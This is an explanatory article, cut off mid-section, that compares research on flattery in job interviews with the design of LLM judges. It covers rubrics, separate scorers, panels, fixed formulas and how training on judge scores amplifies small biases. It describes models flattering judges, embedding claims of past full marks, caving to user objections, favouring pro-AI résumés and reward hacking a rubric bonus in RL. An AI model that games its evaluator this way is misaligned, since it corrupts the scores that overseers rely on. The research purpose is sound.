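No published study appears to have tested split rubrics against flattery directly. Researchers could easily extend the persuasion experiment by Hwang and colleagues to do this. They could score the same solutions with and without a compliment, using a holistic prompt, a split rubric in one call and a split rubric in separate calls. If the compliment raised scores less with the split rubric in one call than with the holistic prompt, the difference would come from the defined criteria. Any further reduction with separate calls would come from keeping the scores apart. The set should include both correct and wrong solutions, because a rubric that made the judge harsher on everything could otherwise look resistant to flattery.

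## Keeping the scorer away from social contact

A rubric can limit how many points a compliment earns, but the person or model applying it still hears or reads the compliment. Employers can also have someone the applicant isn't talking to do the scoring. In their meta-analysis, Peck and Levashina found a corrected correlation of 0.27 between applicants' impression management and interviewers' ratings. For observers' ratings, the correlation was 0.11 and not statistically significant.

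### Interviewers and observers

Both kinds of tactics had a correlation less than half as high when an observer gave the rating:

| Tactics | Rating by the interviewer | Rating by an observer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.27 (23 results, 2,658 people) | 0.11 (8 results, 943 people) |
| Self-focused, such as self-promotion | 0.30 (15 results, 1,777 people) | 0.13 (4 results, 547 people) |
| Other-focused, such as ingratiation | 0.21 (8 results, 881 people) | 0.09 (4 results, 396 people) |

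Peck and Levashina's results favour the argument that interviewers have less attention left for separating evidence from charm because they have to ask questions, keep the conversation going and judge the answers. They had also considered the opposing argument that taking part in a conversation keeps people alert, so an interviewer might notice the tactics and discount them better than a passive observer.

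Liking could also explain the gap, since a compliment probably affects the person who receives it more than it affects an observer. If so, ingratiation should lose more of its effect than self-promotion when an observer does the rating, but both effects fell by the same proportion. With only four observer results for each tactic, this is weak evidence against the liking explanation.

Even the overall gap is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for observers runs from −0.06 to 0.29, which includes the interviewers' 0.27. If we treat the two groups of studies as independent, the difference of 0.16 has an interval of about −0.03 to 0.35, so chance could account for it. Applicants in the observer studies also used the tactics less often, and the studies may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would have interviewers and observers rate the same interviews.

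Observers are not immune to flattery either. The correlation between their ratings and other-focused tactics is small, at 0.09, but its confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.13 excludes zero. Peck and Levashina suggest having one person ask the questions and another do the rating if the employer sees impression management as contamination rather than a skill the job requires.

### Rules on small talk, extra information and questions

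An employer with only one interviewer can still limit small talk between the interviewer and the applicant. Levashina and colleagues describe four levels of control, from strictest to loosest: a ban, planned small talk (standard questions or a fixed number of them), a time limit with free choice of topic, and no guidance. Only 5 percent of the 104 published interviews they examined limited rapport building.

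They expect such limits to improve validity because interviewers form impressions before the first real question, and those impressions may affect how interviewers gather information afterwards. However, they present this as a question for research. A ban might also discard any real information in early impressions of competence. In *Initial evaluations in the interview*, those impressions also predicted a separate interviewer's evaluations.

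Another rule is to withhold résumés and test scores from the interviewer. The best evidence for it comes from McDaniel and colleagues, who found that interviews had lower validity when interviewers could see mental test scores. Validity was 0.16 with the scores and 0.40 without them in structured interviews, and 0.34 with them and 0.57 without them in unstructured ones.

The scores may not have caused the difference. Employers who show interviewers test scores may also use them to decide whom to hire, which would leave less variation among the people whose performance they can observe. Still, an employer loses little by withholding the scores during the interview, because it can consider them afterwards. An employer loses more by withholding a résumé if the interviewer needs it to ask about the applicant's experience.

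A third rule makes applicants hold their questions until the interview is over, which gives them less chance to steer the conversation. Employers can also restrict what interviewers write down. According to *Structured Interviews*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), notes and scores should record what applicants say, and interviewers can't use personal appearance in scoring.

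These rules can make an interview less pleasant. Chapman and Zweig found that students interviewing for short-term jobs were less inclined to accept an offer after a more structured interview, although the researchers did not check whether the students turned offers down. That result concerns structure as a whole, but restrictions on contact could account for much of the dislike because, as Levashina and colleagues point out, applicants may resent being unable to ask questions but never notice the rating scale. Interviewers may also object, since they tend to enjoy interviews more when they can build rapport.

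Applicants might also disclose less without small talk, but research on other kinds of interview doesn't settle this. *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, a comparison of online research interviews, says that people who feel comfortable may be more willing to give accurate information, or may adjust their answers to suit the interviewer. *Quantitative conversations*, on standardised research interviews, cites Weiss's argument that rapport leads people to ingratiate themselves and distort their answers, especially on sensitive subjects. Job applicants already have a strong reason to do both.

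An interviewer may be able to put people at ease without much small talk. In *Rapport building and witness memory*, an experiment with witness interviews, people rated the interviewer's friendliness at an average of 2.25 in the control condition, 2.60 when the interviewer built rapport only through words, and 4.25 when the interviewer did so only through behaviour. If someone else does the scoring, the interviewer can even chat as much as the applicant likes, as long as the scorer sees the interview only from the first real question onward.

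### The same argument in a conversation and side by side

LLM judges don't usually chat with the models they evaluate, but some have to respond to objections. A developer might let the evaluated model contest its score or users challenge a verdict. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether a model yields more to an objection when a user raises it with the model than when the model compares the same arguments side by side.

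Eight models answered multiple-choice questions from five sets, including medicine, logic and everyday reasoning, and the experiment used cases where two models disagreed. In the conversational version, the first model had already answered when a user message presented the second model's full reasoning and asked for a final choice. In the side-by-side version, the first model saw the question and both answers in a single new prompt and had to pick the more accurate one. The first model's original answer was correct in about half the cases, and the competing answer was correct in the rest.

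| Outcome, average of eight models | Rebuttal in a conversation | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the competing answer, all cases | 56% | 44% |
| Gave up a correct answer for a wrong one | 45% | 31% |
| Gave up a wrong answer for a correct one | 66% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models chose the competing answer more often in the conversation than when the answers were shown side by side. The effect was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which chose it in 86.0 percent of cases in the conversation and 56.5 percent side by side. For DeepSeek-V3 the rates were 36.5 and 31.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini chose the competing answer less often in the conversation, in 37.6 percent of cases compared with 46.1 percent side by side.

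In the side-by-side version, models kept more of their correct answers but also missed more of their own mistakes. If half the original answers were correct, the averages in the table imply a final accuracy of about 61 percent in the conversation and 62 percent side by side. The format therefore changed how readily the models switched answers much more than how well they could tell which answer was right. Switching too readily still matters when a judge compares several models, because a judge that gives way in conversation would favour whichever model argues back.

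The tone of an objection had an even larger effect. When a user wrote something like "the answer should be C," models switched 84.5 percent of the time. They switched only 24.1 percent of the time when the user gave the same answer in a formal message, without reasons, and asked them to weigh it against their earlier analysis. The models may have treated "should be" as a correction from someone who knew the answer. Kim and Khashabi did not test the casual wording in the side-by-side version, so we can't tell how much of its effect a new prompt would remove.

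They recommend presenting a disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session. For an LLM judge, this means software should put the original output, the verdict and the objection in a new prompt instead of sending the objection as a reply. The new prompt leaves out the rest of the conversation, so the developer has to copy over any relevant facts from it. The benefit may be smaller for a judge, which has only scored someone else's work, than for the models in the experiment, which were reconsidering their own answers. Current models may also respond differently from the 2024 and 2025 models tested.

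### Résumés that express doubts about AI

A text can also win favour without addressing the judge. Applicants sometimes claim to share an interviewer's opinions, and praise for AI in a résumé might have a similar effect on an LLM that screens applicants. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* with 566 real résumés from a range of occupations. They had an LLM rewrite each résumé's introductory paragraph in four ways without changing the qualifications. One version expressed trust in AI, one was sceptical and stressed checking and human oversight, one described practical use of AI without taking a side, and one did not mention AI.

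Seven models compared the versions in pairs, in both orders. The preference score is

preference = 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

The score is 0 if the two versions win equally often. Without ties, a score of 80 means the first version wins 90 percent of comparisons.

The sceptical version lost overall to each of the other three in all seven models, with preference scores against it ranging from 6 to 81. Compared with the neutral version, the trusting one scored from −34 for Gemini 3 Flash to 37 for GPT-4o. The models seem to have penalised doubts about AI more consistently than they rewarded trust in it.

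These scores overstate how often a real applicant would lose a job for being sceptical. The two résumés in each pair were nearly identical, so even a slight preference could decide the result every time. When Mao and colleagues compared different applicants, attitude had a limited effect relative to differences in qualifications. Some of the preference for résumés that mention AI may be reasonable, because many jobs require AI skills, but the preference appeared even for chefs and fitness workers.

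They then tried to separate attitude from merit with a new prompt. It asked for scores for skills, impact and professionalism, recorded the applicant's attitude to AI in another field, and left that field out of the average. They tested it only on GPT-4o:

| Comparison (a positive score favours the first version) | Standard prompt | Separating prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting or neutral | 36.6 | −11.3 |
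| Trusting or no mention of AI | 81.1 | 13.6 |
| Neutral or no mention of AI | 81.3 | 50.0 |
| Trusting or sceptical | 80.7 | 54.2 |
| Neutral or sceptical | 79.2 | 78.1 |
| No mention of AI or sceptical | 12.9 | 63.1 |

The prompt greatly reduced the advantage of mentioning AI, but the average disadvantage for sceptical applicants in the last three rows rose from 58 to 65. A direct instruction to ignore attitudes to AI unless they showed relevant competence raised it further, to 78. Asking the model to act as a human recruiter changed little.

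Mao and colleagues suggest that the separating prompt may have discarded real evidence. A sentence about checking AI output expresses an attitude, but it can also describe a useful skill. If the judge classifies the whole sentence as attitude, the applicant gets no credit for the skill. The judge also reads the sentence while scoring the other qualities, so the attitude can still affect those scores.

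An employer could delete the introductory paragraph before the judge sees the résumé. That would have removed the effect in this experiment, because the versions differed only in that paragraph. But it would also remove any qualifications that an applicant mentions only there.

### Hiding the author

Developers can remove the name of the model that produced an output, much as an employer can remove an applicant's name from a résumé. Mao and colleagues tested the effect of such information in a second experiment by having GPT-4o play the members of company boards. Each board voted on the same business proposals twice, once with the proposals labeled as written by AI and once with a human author named on the label.

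The label made no difference to boards whose members were told to trust AI. Boards whose members were told to be sceptical approved 9.1 percentage points fewer proposals when the label said AI. Boards with a neutral attitude or no stated view had drops of 1.3 and 2.6 points. The percentages are based on 77 proposals, so the sceptical boards' drop amounts to seven approvals. Five of those seven were for proposals that the researchers had given a fatal flaw. Hiding the label would have made the votes more consistent, but it would also have removed a cue that made the sceptical boards more careful with bad proposals.

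A judge usually doesn't need the name of the model that wrote an output. A reply that promises a 60-day return period is wrong whichever company's model wrote it. But the judge may need to be told what the model could do. If a reply says that the customer's order was checked, the judge can recognise this as false only if it has been told that the model had no access to orders. The developer can give the judge a list of the model's tools without naming the model.

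Removing the name from an output doesn't hide its style. Mao and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs preferred text that resembled their own writing. Having another model paraphrase every output might disguise the style, but it could also fix errors or introduce new ones, so the judge would no longer be scoring the original.

### Removing text aimed at the judge

Software can delete some text from the output before the judge reads it. Suppose a model ends an essay with a note that an expert has approved it and that the judge gave full marks to similar essays. These claims do nothing for the essay's reader, and the judge usually can't check them, so deleting them loses little. In the mathematics experiment by Hwang and colleagues, claims about the judge's past verdicts raised scores more than any other kind of persuasion.

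The compliments in the headphones example need different treatment. The model addressed them to the customer, so they are part of the service the judge has to assess. If the software deletes them, the judge can't tell whether the reply was polite, curt or sycophantic, so a developer who wants to measure sycophancy has to leave them in.

Finding the right passages to remove is also difficult. A fixed list of phrases will miss new wordings. A second model can search for sentences aimed at the judge, but it may also follow instructions in them. Its task is narrower than scoring, though, and people can check a sample of its deletions. The developer should keep the original output, because an attempt to influence the judge is important evidence about the model being judged, even if it doesn't affect the score.

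Deleting persuasive wording leaves any misleading argument in place. In the study by Cai and colleagues, it would probably have changed little, because plain explanations misled the judges about as much as persuasive ones. Removing the explanations too would have made the judges reject more correct answers.

For a narrow factual criterion, the software can extract the relevant fact instead. One model could copy the sentence about the return period from the headphones reply, and the judge could compare its "60 days" with the shop's 30. The judge would never see the compliments, which would otherwise appear in every call of the split rubric. This works less well when the fact depends on its context. If a reply has "60 days" in one sentence and limits this to furniture in the next, extracting only the first sentence would make a correct answer look wrong.

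### One model for the conversation and another for the score

Some qualities show up only in conversation, such as whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. To test them, a developer can have one model talk to the evaluated model and a second model score the transcript. Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works this way. The first model can be friendly, hostile or easily flattered, as the test requires, and doesn't have to score the conversation afterwards.

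Kim and Khashabi's results suggest that this separation could help even if the same model plays both parts, since their models usually yielded less to an argument when they were given it as material to evaluate. But they tested single objections to multiple-choice answers, so the benefit for long transcripts is uncertain. A judge that reads the whole transcript is also exposed to every compliment in it, like the observers whose ratings still correlated slightly with ingratiation.

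A separate judge can't correct for a conversation that was too easy on the evaluated model. If the evaluated model's flattery leads the conversing model to ask simpler questions or accept a vague answer, the transcript will show a good performance on an easier test. Developers can prevent this by fixing all the questions in advance, but then the conversing model can't follow up on a polished answer with little content.

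Follow-up questions can reveal what the interviewer is looking for. Levashina and colleagues describe a study in which applicants faked more when interviewers probed their answers. Some applicants said afterwards that the probes had shown them which answers mattered. Levashina and colleagues therefore recommend planned, neutral follow-ups that interviewers use the same way for every applicant, mainly when an answer is clearly inadequate.

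The conversing model could work from a similar list. If a reply about headphones omits the return period, the model could ask "How long do I have to return them?", which doesn't reveal the answer. If the transcript still doesn't settle a criterion, the judge can mark it as undecided instead of guessing, and the developer can run another conversation that includes the missing question.

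## Panels, repeated ratings and fixed formulas

Developers sometimes use several judges, because even a judge that never talks to the evaluated model can misjudge its output. Employers also use panels. Levashina and colleagues found more than one interviewer in 61 percent of 31 published interviews from real hiring. Only 19 percent of the 31 combined ratings by a statistical rule, and 6 percent barred interviewers from discussing applicants between interviews. Research on hiring suggests that employers who don't use a statistical rule lose much of the potential benefit of extra interviewers.

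### What several interviewers add

The average reliabilities given earlier, 0.59 for highly structured interviews and 0.37 for unstructured ones, come from a meta-analysis by Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995). They also found that multiple ratings helped when combined by a fixed rule, but found no evidence of a benefit when interviewers combined them subjectively. Huffcutt (1992), in *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure*, reached a similar result and also found higher validity when the same interviewer or panel saw every applicant. A harsh panel that sees every applicant lowers all their scores, so its harshness doesn't affect who gets the job.

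A later meta-analysis of 125 coefficients, *Employment Interview Reliability*, confirms that interviewers agree more when they rate the same interview, with an average reliability of 0.74 for panels and 0.44 for separate interviews. Much of the extra agreement does not indicate accuracy, because everyone on a panel sees the applicant on the same good day and hears the same well-placed compliment.

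Panels don't seem to predict job performance better either. McDaniel and colleagues found a corrected validity of 0.32 for panels and 0.43 for single interviewers. Structure explains part of that gap, because about 71 percent of the people in the panel results had unstructured interviews, compared with 16 percent in the single-interviewer results. But panels had no advantage within either kind of interview. Validity was 0.38 for panels and 0.46 for single interviewers in structured interviews, and 0.33 and 0.34 in unstructured ones. *Panel versus individual interviews* examined other possible causes, including a greater share of psychologists among the single interviewers. These comparisons give employers little reason to have several people interview a candidate together, though they don't prove that panels make prediction worse.

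Separate interviews have a better case. If their errors are independent, averaging three unstructured interviews raises reliability from 0.37 to

0.37 / (0.37 + 0.63/3) = 0.64

which is slightly above the 0.59 for one highly structured interview. This fits Schmidt and Zimmerman's result for averages of three or four unstructured interviews.

### How much error averaging removes

Judges who read the same output rarely make independent errors. Suppose each of k judges has the same error variance, and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ. The variance of their summed errors contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Averaging divides that total by k², which gives

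error variance of the average = single-judge variance × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. With five judges and ρ = 0.6, 68 percent of the variance remains (0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68). Because k independent judges would leave 1/k of the variance, this panel is equivalent to 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent judges. The typical error falls even less than the variance because it is proportional to the square root of the variance. If one judge is typically off by 0.50 points, the panel is typically off by 0.41.

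The table applies the formula to the correlations Hossain and colleagues measured and to an assumed value for repeated calls to one consistent judge.

| Correlation of errors | Situation | Variance left with five judges | Worth in independent judges | Limit with any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 20% | 5.0 | None |
| 0.24 | Different models | 39% | 2.6 | 4.2 |
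| 0.38 | Judges that differ only in their training seed | 50% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.60 | The example above | 68% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | Repeated calls to one judge (assumed) | 92% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Repeated calls to the same judge help least because each call repeats the judge's fixed errors, so averaging the scores makes them steadier but hardly more accurate. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* describes a panel that also gained little from its size. By this formula, nine judges are worth two independent ones when their errors correlate at about 0.44.

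Averaging scores does not reduce a bias toward flattery that all the judges share. If each of five judges adds 0.3 points to a flattering reply, their average also adds 0.3 points. Averaging does reduce random error, so the bonus rises from 60 percent of the typical error for a single judge to 73 percent for the panel. The panel would therefore favour the flattering reply more consistently than one judge would.

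A panel reduces the flattery bonus only if its judges respond to flattery differently. In the mathematics experiment by Hwang and colleagues, compliments raised some judges' scores and usually lowered GPT-4o's. If three judges add 0.3 points and two subtract 0.2, the panel's average rises by 0.1. A developer can't count on judges offsetting each other this way without testing each one on the same replies with and without the compliment.

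### Nine test sets and the same mistakes

Rao and Callison-Burch examined how often different kinds of judge make the same mistake. All their judges gave verdicts on the same 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion. The pairs came from nine test sets with human ratings, including chemistry answers, health advice from chatbots, essays by language learners and casual dialogue. The main comparison used three inexpensive LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and two typed decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models write no reasoning, so they might make different mistakes from the LLM judges.

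The researchers tested this on 84 of Jev's errors, the 12 most confident from each of the seven test sets with graded scales. The LLM judges repeated Jev's error in 242 of their 252 verdicts on these pairs, which is the 96 percent mentioned earlier. If their errors were independent, about 127, or half, would be expected. That expected share is high because it is based on how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other responses with the same criterion and human rating, so it already accounts for severity that the judges share.

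The share stayed between about 95 and 97 percent when the LLM judges read the whole rubric at once, when they used more reasoning, and when the researchers switched to each company's more expensive model. For the Decider's most confident errors, the share was 86.5 percent, compared with an expected 48 percent.

Some of these errors may be defensible verdicts. Human raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 that came from test sets with several raters, so a judge that repeated Jev's answer may just have sided with the minority. Disagreement can't explain 11 of the 12 errors in a separate sample on health advice, because the doctors who rated those 11 were unanimous. Across all 12, the LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if their errors were independent.

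Rao and Callison-Burch then combined the three LLM judges into a jury, which took the majority verdict on yes-or-no criteria and the middle rating on graded ones. The jury was never more accurate than the best single judge. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human rating on five of the test sets. The jury figures are approximate because they leave out a few pairs that at least one judge did not score.

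| Test set | OpenAI judge | Google judge | DeepSeek judge | Jury of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 70.4 | 79.6 | 76.4 | 77.4 |
| Chemistry answers | 77.8 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Long explanations | 71.6 | 67.4 | 65.0 | 69.5 |
| Assistant replies | 39.2 | 54.6 | 46.8 | 46.4 |
| Learners' essays | 14.1 | 29.8 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

The comparison slightly favors the single judge, because the researchers picked the best one with hindsight. A jury still gives a developer who doesn't know which judge is best some protection against choosing the worst. But on the essays, the two weaker judges usually outvoted the better one. All the LLM judges were harsher than the human raters, who put 36 percent of essay ratings in the top two levels, compared with at most about 4 percent for any LLM judge.

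Letting Jev decide the easy cases and passing the uncertain ones to an LLM judge saved money but added little accuracy. With the inexpensive LLM judges, it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the cut-off with hindsight. The gain was small because Jev was rarely right where the LLM judge was wrong.

### When a mixed panel helps

Verga and colleagues made an early argument for mixed panels in 2024. Rao and Callison-Burch cite their work as evidence that juries of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. This makes sense when the bias differs between judges. For example, if each judge favours models from its own company, the other judges can outvote it. The later results don't contradict this, but they show that using models from three companies doesn't protect against mistakes that all three make.

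A panel can also show how judges differ in severity. Patel and colleagues had five LLM judges score the answers to their 820 reasoning problems, and the judges' scores correlated at 0.92 on average. After the researchers estimated and corrected for each judge's leniency, any single judge ranked a model within three places of where the full panel ranked it. A developer with a similar benchmark could use several judges once, to estimate their leniency, and then score new models with just one. The high correlation mostly reflects real differences between good and bad answers, so it doesn't show how many errors the judges share.

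Sometimes one judge is better than the rest. The Decider matched the human ratings on 47 percent of the essay verdicts, far more than any of the three LLM judges in the table. Those three could outvote it on a jury, and no jury that Rao and Callison-Burch tried was significantly more accurate than its best member. However, they couldn't explain the Decider's result, and nearly half of the essay ratings depended on how they rounded the average of two raters' scores. Developers can best decide whether to add a judge by checking, on a sample of outputs with trustworthy human scores, whether it is right where the others are wrong.

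### Formulas and overall judgment

Employers have to combine different kinds of evidence as well as different raters' scores. They can use a formula, such as a weighted sum of interview and test scores, or have an expert judge all the evidence as a whole. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies that compared the two methods on largely the same information about the same kinds of people. The table gives each method's average correlation with each outcome.

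| Outcome | Formula | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The higher-scored of two random applicants would be the better worker 64.5 percent of the time when a fixed formula set the scores and 59 percent of the time when experts' overall judgment did, as calculated by Dunlap's method. The experts knew the jobs, and in many of the studies they had more information than the fixed formula used.

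These averages may overstate the formulas' advantage. Many of the studies used weights fitted to their own data, and such weights work less well on new people. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, but with their strictest correction the advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. Five of the nine job performance samples avoid the problem because the researchers weighted every score equally. The formula did better in all five, with correlations averaging 0.33 compared with 0.23 for overall judgment. This advantage is smaller than the one in the averages above.

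Formulas have also done well outside hiring. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinical judgement. They were substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, so a formula is a sensible default but doesn't guarantee a better prediction.

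A large part of the experts' problem is inconsistency. An expert may count work experience heavily for one applicant and lightly for the next. Researchers can estimate an expert's average weights and apply them to every applicant. Kuncel and colleagues report that this model consistently predicts better than the expert, whose departures from the average weights mostly add error rather than insight. They suggest that experts may also give too much weight to an applicant's personality or demeanour, which could let flattery influence their judgements.

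### Confidence after a meaningless interview

Extra information can make an overall judgment worse. In *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grades for a term. Before predicting, they saw the student's earlier grades and were told that these were the best statistical predictor. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not interviewed. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one. Earlier grades alone would have correlated at 0.65.

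In one version, the interviewee secretly switched to meaningless answers halfway through. Interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewee chose between them using the first letters of the question's last two words. The interviewers were no less confident afterwards. On a four-point scale, their average rating of how much they could infer about the person was 2.85, compared with 2.72 when all the answers were true. In a later survey, 57 percent of students preferred an interview with random answers to no interview.

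The evidence that interviews reduce accuracy is weaker than the evidence that they create misplaced confidence. The first experiment used only five interviewees, two of them over two terms. When 64 other students watched recorded interviews with eight new interviewees, accuracy barely changed. Their predictions correlated with the grades at 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without one.

Misplaced confidence is also a problem with LLM judges. In the tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev was usually more accurate when it was more confident, but its high-confidence errors were also the ones the LLM judges were most likely to repeat. A developer who accepts a verdict because one judge is sure and three others agree would let those errors through.

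### Weighted sums, minimums and caps

For an LLM judge, the formula is a weighted sum. The judge scores each criterion, and software computes

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is the score on a criterion and w is its weight, which the developer sets before seeing any outputs. If the developer asks the judge for an overall score instead, the judge can in effect choose new weights for every output. It might treat a wrong return period as serious in a curt reply and forgive it in a charming one.

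No published study appears to have compared how well the two methods resist flattery in LLM judges. The benefit may be smaller than for human experts, since many LLM judges are already consistent. A developer can check by having the judge give a few hundred outputs both criterion scores and an overall score, then fitting a formula that predicts the overall score from the criterion scores. If flattering outputs tend to get a higher overall score than the formula predicts, the judge is giving credit for something outside the criteria.

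Some formulas still depend on the judge's impression. Patel and colleagues multiply each criterion score by the judge's stated confidence and then average the products. A criterion that the judge considers fully met, with a confidence of 0.6, therefore counts as 0.6. If assertive wording makes the judge more confident, an assertive answer scores higher than a hedged one with the same criterion scores, which fixed weights would prevent.

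A fixed sum has another weakness, which is that points are interchangeable. Charm on one criterion can make up for an error on another. In this example, with invented scores, a customer asks about the shop's 30-day return period, and the judge scores two replies from 0 to 2 on each criterion:

| | Curt but correct | Charming but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return period | 2 | 0 |
| Next step | 1 | 1 |
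| Clarity | 1 | 2 |
| Courtesy | 0 | 2 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 5 |
| Sum with the return period counted twice | 6 | 5 |
| Plain sum, limited to 2 if the return period scores 0 | 4 | 2 |

The plain sum puts the wrong reply ahead, although every score is reasonable. Counting the return period twice reverses the order by a small margin. If the wrong reply had also earned full marks for the next step, the two would tie at 6. A sufficiently pleasant reply can make up for an error whenever the remaining criteria together are worth at least as many points as the error loses. A cap prevents this, as does a minimum score below which a reply fails outright.

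Caps also answer a common objection to formulas. Defenders of overall judgment argue that a person would notice a rare fact that should settle a decision whatever the other evidence suggests, and that a formula would miss it. Dana and colleagues discuss such facts, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called "broken legs". A developer can write the foreseeable ones into the formula as caps. If the judge finds any others, it can flag the output for a person to read without changing its score.

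With a cap, one mistaken verdict does more damage. Suppose a reply deserves 8 out of 8, but the judge wrongly gives it 0 for the return period. A plain sum falls to 6, while the capped total falls to 2. Caps therefore suit criteria that a judge can check against a stated fact, such as the length of the return period, better than criteria such as "gives sound advice". Even then, people should read a sample of the capped replies, because a second judge may have made the same mistake as the first.

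## When the candidate is trained on the scores

A judge that scores ordinary replies well can still fail once a model trains on its scores. Job applicants adapt to their assessors too.

### How applicants adapt

According to *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025), applicants are most likely to fake when they know, or think they know, which behaviour the employer is assessing and can guess what will score well. Coaching and leaked questions help with both. An applicant who expects a question about a missed deadline can prepare a story, and a coach who knows the rating form can advise them to say they warned the client early. If the employer changes the question, the story may become useless, but the coach's advice still works until the form changes too.

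People also adapt to assessors they know almost nothing about. Goergen and colleagues had 513 people imagine applying to a college and told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. Those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (an average of 6.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.59) and believed more strongly that the assessor valued analytical traits. Petrova (2026), in *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical*, reports that the shift disappeared when people first wrote down reasons an AI might be good at reading feelings. In a simulation based on the results, more than a quarter of those who passed a strict cut-off under AI assessment would have failed it under human assessment.

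These are mostly self-descriptions, but people also change how they do paid work when they know an AI will judge it. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30 percent. Participants who knew that ChatGPT would do the ranking wrote longer captions than those who expected a graduate student (251 characters compared with 229) and spent less time on them. They were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers inferred mainly from whether they pasted in text. At a given length, their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse, whether people or an LLM graded them.

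Applicants seem to flatter more when they have someone in mind to flatter. *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience* (Orji, 2025) found that when applicants recorded their answers alone, information about the evaluator increased honest ingratiation but not honest self-promotion. *Is anybody listening?* (Langer, König and Hemsing, 2020) found less deceptive impression management in a mock interview with 124 people when participants expected automatic scoring. Applicants' habits may have changed since then. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (Sakib, Rayasam and Dey, 2026) describes applicants using workarounds and deception against AI interviewers, partly because they considered the systems unfair.

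All these people had to guess what the scorer wanted, and they could guess wrong. A model in training gets the actual score for every attempt, so it can learn to flatter a judge without first guessing that flattery raises scores.

### How scores change a model

One common training method, group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, had a model write 16 answers to each prompt. A judge scored them, and the software converted each score into an advantage:

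advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The algorithm then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Because of the division, even a tiny bias can have a large effect. Suppose all 16 answers are equally good, but four contain a compliment that earns an extra 0.05 points. Each flattering answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58. A bonus of 0.5 points would give the same advantages. Differences in quality and random variation in the scores normally reduce the effect of a small bonus. But once a model answers a prompt about as well as it can, much of the remaining difference between scores may come from the judge's biases.

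Reward models trained on people's choices can also turn a weak tendency into a fixed bonus. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, describe the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer 1 depends on the difference between the two rewards:

P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Suppose people choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 55 percent of the time. The reward model that best fits those choices would add ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, to the score of every flattering answer, even though people chose the less flattering one 45 percent of the time.

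### Selection and training compared

An employer chooses among applicants as they are, whereas training changes the model. This invented example compares the two. Let

score = quality + b × flattery

with quality and flattery both measured in standard deviations and unrelated to each other. Set b to 0.17, borrowed loosely from the average correlation between ingratiation and interview ratings.

Suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and flattery follow bell curves, that answer will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality and 0.42 above it in flattery, so selection raises quality about six times as much.

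Training can increase both, at a cost. The cost represents the difficulty of learning and the penalty that many training methods impose for moving far from the original model. If it grows with the square of each change, training maximises

quality + b × flattery − (c/2) × quality² − (d/2) × flattery²

The maximum is at quality = 1/c and flattery = b/d, which gives

rise in flattery / rise in quality = b × c/d

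If flattery is 20 times easier to increase than quality, c/d is 20 and flattery rises 3.4 times as much as quality. Even if b were halved, flattery would rise 1.7 times as much. The factor of 20 is a guess, but a large factor is plausible because adding a compliment takes only a sentence, while solving harder problems takes new ability. With b at 0.17, flattery rises more than quality whenever it is at least six times easier to increase.

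Quality never falls in this example because flattery doesn't interfere with it. In practice, flattery can lower quality, for instance when a model agrees with a user's false statement.

### Training on a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a reward of almost the same form in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second checked for a single irrelevant feature, which earned a bonus of 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on general instructions and medical questions. Each run used one of four features: particular words, a blessing, a fixed format, or praise of the answer within the answer itself.

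The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The table shows when this began, along with an odds ratio from early in training. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

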